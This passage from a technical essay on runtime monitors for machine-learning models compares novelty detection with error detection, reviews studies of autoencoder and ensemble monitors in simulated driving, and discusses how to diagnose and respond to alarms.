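A model can also rely on a broken assumption and still give the right output. Suppose a controller averages the readings of the two thermometers and opens a valve when the average is more than 5 degrees above normal, and the first thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. If the true temperature is normal, the readings $(2,0)$ average 1, and the valve correctly stays shut. If the true temperature is 4.5 degrees above normal, the readings $(6.5,4.5)$ average 5.5, and the valve opens when it should not. The residual is $(1,-1)$ in both cases, so no score computed from it can separate the harmless case from the harmful one.

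Finally, the output can be wrong even when the input is familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. A perfect novelty detector would accept all 127, because training images are in-distribution.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by the third claim alone. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the model's *scope* is the set of inputs that it gets right:

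$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor accepts the inputs in this set and rejects all others. On this view, novelty detection is a poor substitute for the real task, for two reasons.

Nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images moderately, accuracy fell by about 13%, but the classifier still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. Whether those images count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice, but anyone with the right labels can check whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

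Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three normal datasets with nine abnormal ones: three with new classes; three with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels; and three with adversarial images. With two classifiers for each pair, this gave 54 tests. When the abnormal images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. It missed more for altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

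The 7% depends on how many abnormal images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on normal images and necessarily wrong on every image of a new class. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. If only 1 image in 1,000 belongs to the new class, 100,000 images produce 4,995 errors on normal images and 100 on the new class, so the same detector catches about 2% of the errors. The argument is stronger in ordinary operation than the benchmark figure suggests.

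Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, none of which used reconstruction. The results depended on whether the task was to catch novel images or errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images, caught the largest share of errors but not of novel images. The rankings of reconstruction and distance detectors in the last section may also change when the task is to catch errors.

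One suggestion is to fit a monitor only on training examples that the model gets right. This raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were correct. The same step might help an autoencoder less, because a single stray example can enlarge a box but has little effect on an error averaged over 50,000 images.

### When there is no right answer

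The best reply to Guérin and colleagues starts from the fact that some inputs have no correct label, such as a kumquat shown to a classifier of kittens and puppies. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and they count every answer the classifier gives for an input from a new class as an error.

The harder cases are unfamiliar inputs that the model happens to get right. A steering network trained without snow may steer straight ahead in it, which is correct until the road bends. An evaluation that judges alarms by whether the model made an error counts an alarm on the straight stretch as false. Yet the driver needed the warning, because the reason to trust the network was its good record on sunny roads, which is little evidence of how it will perform in snow. This evaluation also needs labelled examples, which engineers have only for conditions they thought to collect.

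How much weight this reply deserves depends on the decision. For a single scan, it matters whether that diagnosis is right. For a car about to drive another ten miles in snow, the average error rate in snow matters more than whether the model got the last frame right. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that would suit the second case. It counts a set of images as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen level. They set it aside because it cannot classify a single image.

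Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat novelty detection as a task in its own right and argue that many detectors do not perform it. A distance detector on a classifier's embeddings tests whether the features are far from the training features, and a confidence score tests whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, so the absence of an alarm does not establish that the input is familiar. For example, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

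More recent work mostly treats the two tasks as different but related. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for novelty detection did relatively poorly at detecting a model's errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, combine the tasks by using two scores, one for familiarity and one for confidence, and accepting an answer only if both pass their thresholds. They then measure the risk among accepted answers:

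$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on normal inputs} + \text{out-of-distribution inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

If the system accepts 100 images, of which 90 are normal and correctly labelled, 4 are normal and mislabelled, and 6 are out-of-distribution, the risk is 10%, because the formula counts both the mislabelled and the out-of-distribution images as errors. That suits images from new classes, where every label is wrong. On snowy roads, the formula would count good steering as a failure, and the two sides disagree about whether it should. Adding a novelty score to a confidence score clearly helped when the abnormal images were very different from the normal ones, but only marginally when they were similar.

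### Predicting failures in simulated driving

Researchers can test reconstruction monitors against failures in simulated driving, because a simulator can record every crash. Pomerleau's correlation of 0.92 between reconstruction error and steering error came from a quarter of a mile of road. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test of their monitor, SelfOracle, with three driving networks on three tracks.

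SelfOracle's autoencoder learns to copy images from the front camera during sunny laps. In operation, SelfOracle averages the mean squared error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. It sets the alarm threshold from a gamma curve fitted to the errors on normal driving, the same kind of curve that Kent later proposed. SelfOracle receives nothing from the driving network, so its only link to that network is the shared training data.

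Stocco and colleagues added darkness, rain, snow and fog to the simulator and recorded when the car hit something or left the road. To count as a prediction, an alarm had to come within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The version with a variational autoencoder gave these results:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, sunny | False alarms, altered conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
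|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

Each false-alarm rate is a share of the windows not followed by a failure. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6% for that setting. The detailed results also count only the first of several consecutive false alarms, on the grounds that it would already have triggered a response.

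SelfOracle predicted most failures, but about seven in ten of its alarms in altered conditions came when the car was not about to fail. Its performance barely declined when Stocco and colleagues required predictions up to six seconds ahead. They suggest this is partly because the weather was abnormal for long stretches before each failure. The detector may have been recognising weather in which crashes are likely, more than signs of a particular crash.

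They also tested their own version of DeepRoad, which measures the distance between an image and the training images using features from a pretrained classifier. At the looser setting, it predicted 33% of failures and raised false alarms in 9.7% of the uneventful windows in altered conditions. This result favours reconstruction, but their version reduced each image's features to three numbers, which may have discarded most of the information a distance detector needs.

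*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later separated failures caused by the weather from failures caused by the driving network. The network failures came from recordings of deliberately faulty networks driving in the familiar sunshine. The paper compares SelfOracle with ThirdEye, which uses maps of the driving network's attention, and with a *deep ensemble*, several driving networks trained from different random initial weights. The ensemble raises an alarm when its members disagree about the steering angle. The table gives the share of failures each method predicted, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure, with the share of its alarms that were correct in brackets.

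| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% (72%) | 94% (19%) | 100% (42%) |
| Milder weather | 84% (44%) | 75% (12%) | 92% (96%) |
| Faulty driving network, sunny | 57% (65%) | 95% (43%) | 95% (100%) |

SelfOracle's drop to 57% is expected, given the distinction between unusual inputs and wrong outputs. It is perhaps surprising that it caught so many failures in normal weather. It likely caught them because a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera view becomes unfamiliar. Consistent with this, SelfOracle caught 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead.

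The ensemble's advantage is harder to interpret. Its members appear to have been sound networks scoring images recorded while a faulty network drove, so their disagreement did not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. The ensemble may just have been more sensitive to a bad position on the road. Grewal and colleagues also reported each method's results at the threshold that worked best in these tests. Still, the ensemble was fast enough to use, since its five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

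*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also uses SelfOracle as a baseline. Its own method alters driving scenes with an image generator and checks whether the driving network behaves consistently. The best version predicted 71.9% of 196 failures, and 66% of its alarms were correct, compared with 54.6% and 37% for SelfOracle. But the SelfOracle figures are repeated from the original experiment's stricter setting. At the looser setting, SelfOracle predicted 76.0% of failures on the same driving network with a false-alarm rate of 13.4%, compared with 15.0% for the new method. The new method's alarms look more accurate because its test had only 480 normal windows, while SelfOracle's had 3,142. With 3,142 normal windows and the same error rates, only about 23% of the new method's alarms would have been correct.

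Engineers who have labelled failures can train a monitor to predict them directly. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) found that saliency maps from the driving network predicted its steering errors better than camera images did, which suggests that access to the model's internals helps a monitor. However, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that a route planner's internal activations predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.868, while the car's state, the driving command and the planned route reached 0.924. Adding the activations to these gave no statistically clear improvement. The two results are compatible because a planned route shows what the model is about to do, which a camera image alone does not. SelfOracle has the same limitation as the camera-image predictor, and giving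 a reconstruction monitor the model's outputs may be a simpler remedy than giving it the hidden layers.

### Using the residual to find the cause

The residual can mark the abnormal part of an input, as it did with the robot arm's defective elbow, and its pattern may also suggest what went wrong. In an image, a compact patch of error may come from an unknown object, while error across the whole frame is more typical of fog or a change of camera.

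Knowing what caused an alarm can help in choosing a response. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor or noise removal can help when a sensor fails, but not when the objects have changed, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter coats. They add that if the object belongs to a class the model has never learned, the response should not depend on a better estimate of the right answer.

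But the largest residual need not be at the cause. Suppose three sensors measure the same process, and the first always reads three times as much as each of the others, so normal readings have the form $(3c,c,c)$. A linear autoencoder with one code unit learns this line. The process is at zero, but the first sensor fails and reads 11. The closest point on the line to $(11,0,0)$ is $(9,3,3)$, so the residual is

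$$(11,0,0)-(9,3,3) = (2,-3,-3)$$

The two healthy sensors have larger residuals than the faulty one because the faulty reading dominated the code. The decoder then predicted values for the healthy sensors that did not match their actual readings.

With enough sensors, an engineer can look for a faulty one by leaving out each in turn and checking whether the remaining readings are consistent. Without the first sensor, the readings are $(0,0)$, which are consistent. Without either the second or the third, they are $(11,0)$, which break the three-to-one relation. If only one sensor is faulty, it must be the first. For a non-linear autoencoder, this check requires a network that can handle missing inputs or a separate network for each combination of sensors.

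The residual may correctly mark what is unusual in an input without marking what caused the monitored model's error. For example, a car might leave the road because of a faded lane marking while a new billboard produces most of the residual. An engineer can test whether the billboard was the cause by replacing it with its reconstruction and running the driving network again. If the steering stays the same, the billboard was probably not the cause. This test works only if the replacement does not introduce something else unfamiliar.

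### Responses and the false alarms they allow

Of the immediate responses to an alarm, slowing down remains practical with the most false alarms. If a car drives 4.6% of its route at half speed because of false alarms, its journey takes 4.6% longer. This kind of delay could be acceptable for Richter and Roy's robot, but slowing abruptly in traffic can itself be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. If the system stopped the car for every object, the car would be of little use.

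Handing control to a person requires far fewer false alarms. With three-second windows, a rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather, and a driver would probably start to ignore them. SelfOracle's stricter setting would reduce this to two or three an hour, but it predicted only 56% of failures. The alarm must also come early. Grewal and colleagues cite evidence that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour in their simulator, but someone who has not been watching the road may need longer.

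With two monitors, a system can require stronger evidence for some responses than for others. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector that looks for visible signs of failure with a predictor that judges where a robot's proposed action will lead. In one set of tests, both raised an alarm in 41 failed runs and 6 successful ones. The predictor alone raised an alarm in 17 more failures and 7 more successes, and the detector alone caught another 4 failures. Acting on either alarm instead of requiring both would therefore catch 62 failures rather than 41, but would increase false alarms from 6 to at least 13. A robot could slow down after either alarm and call a person only after both.

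A model can also abstain and pass the case to a person. This works only where waiting is safe, so it suits a medical scan better than a moving car. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how many cases people can review. If a hospital processes 1,000 normal scans a day, a 5% rate sends 50 of them to a doctor unnecessarily. Abstaining also doesn't catch mistakes on cases that look familiar, so doctors cannot assume that the remaining answers are correct.

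A high false-alarm rate can be acceptable when flagged inputs are collected for later training, because nobody has to act on them at once. Normal inputs that the autoencoder copied badly are also useful examples for training it. Labelling still costs money, and when abnormal inputs are rare, most of the labelled inputs will be normal. Engineers should also label a random sample of unflagged inputs. Comparing the monitored model's error rates on the two groups shows whether errors are more likely on flagged inputs. The unflagged sample also reveals mistakes on familiar inputs that the autoencoder would not have flagged.
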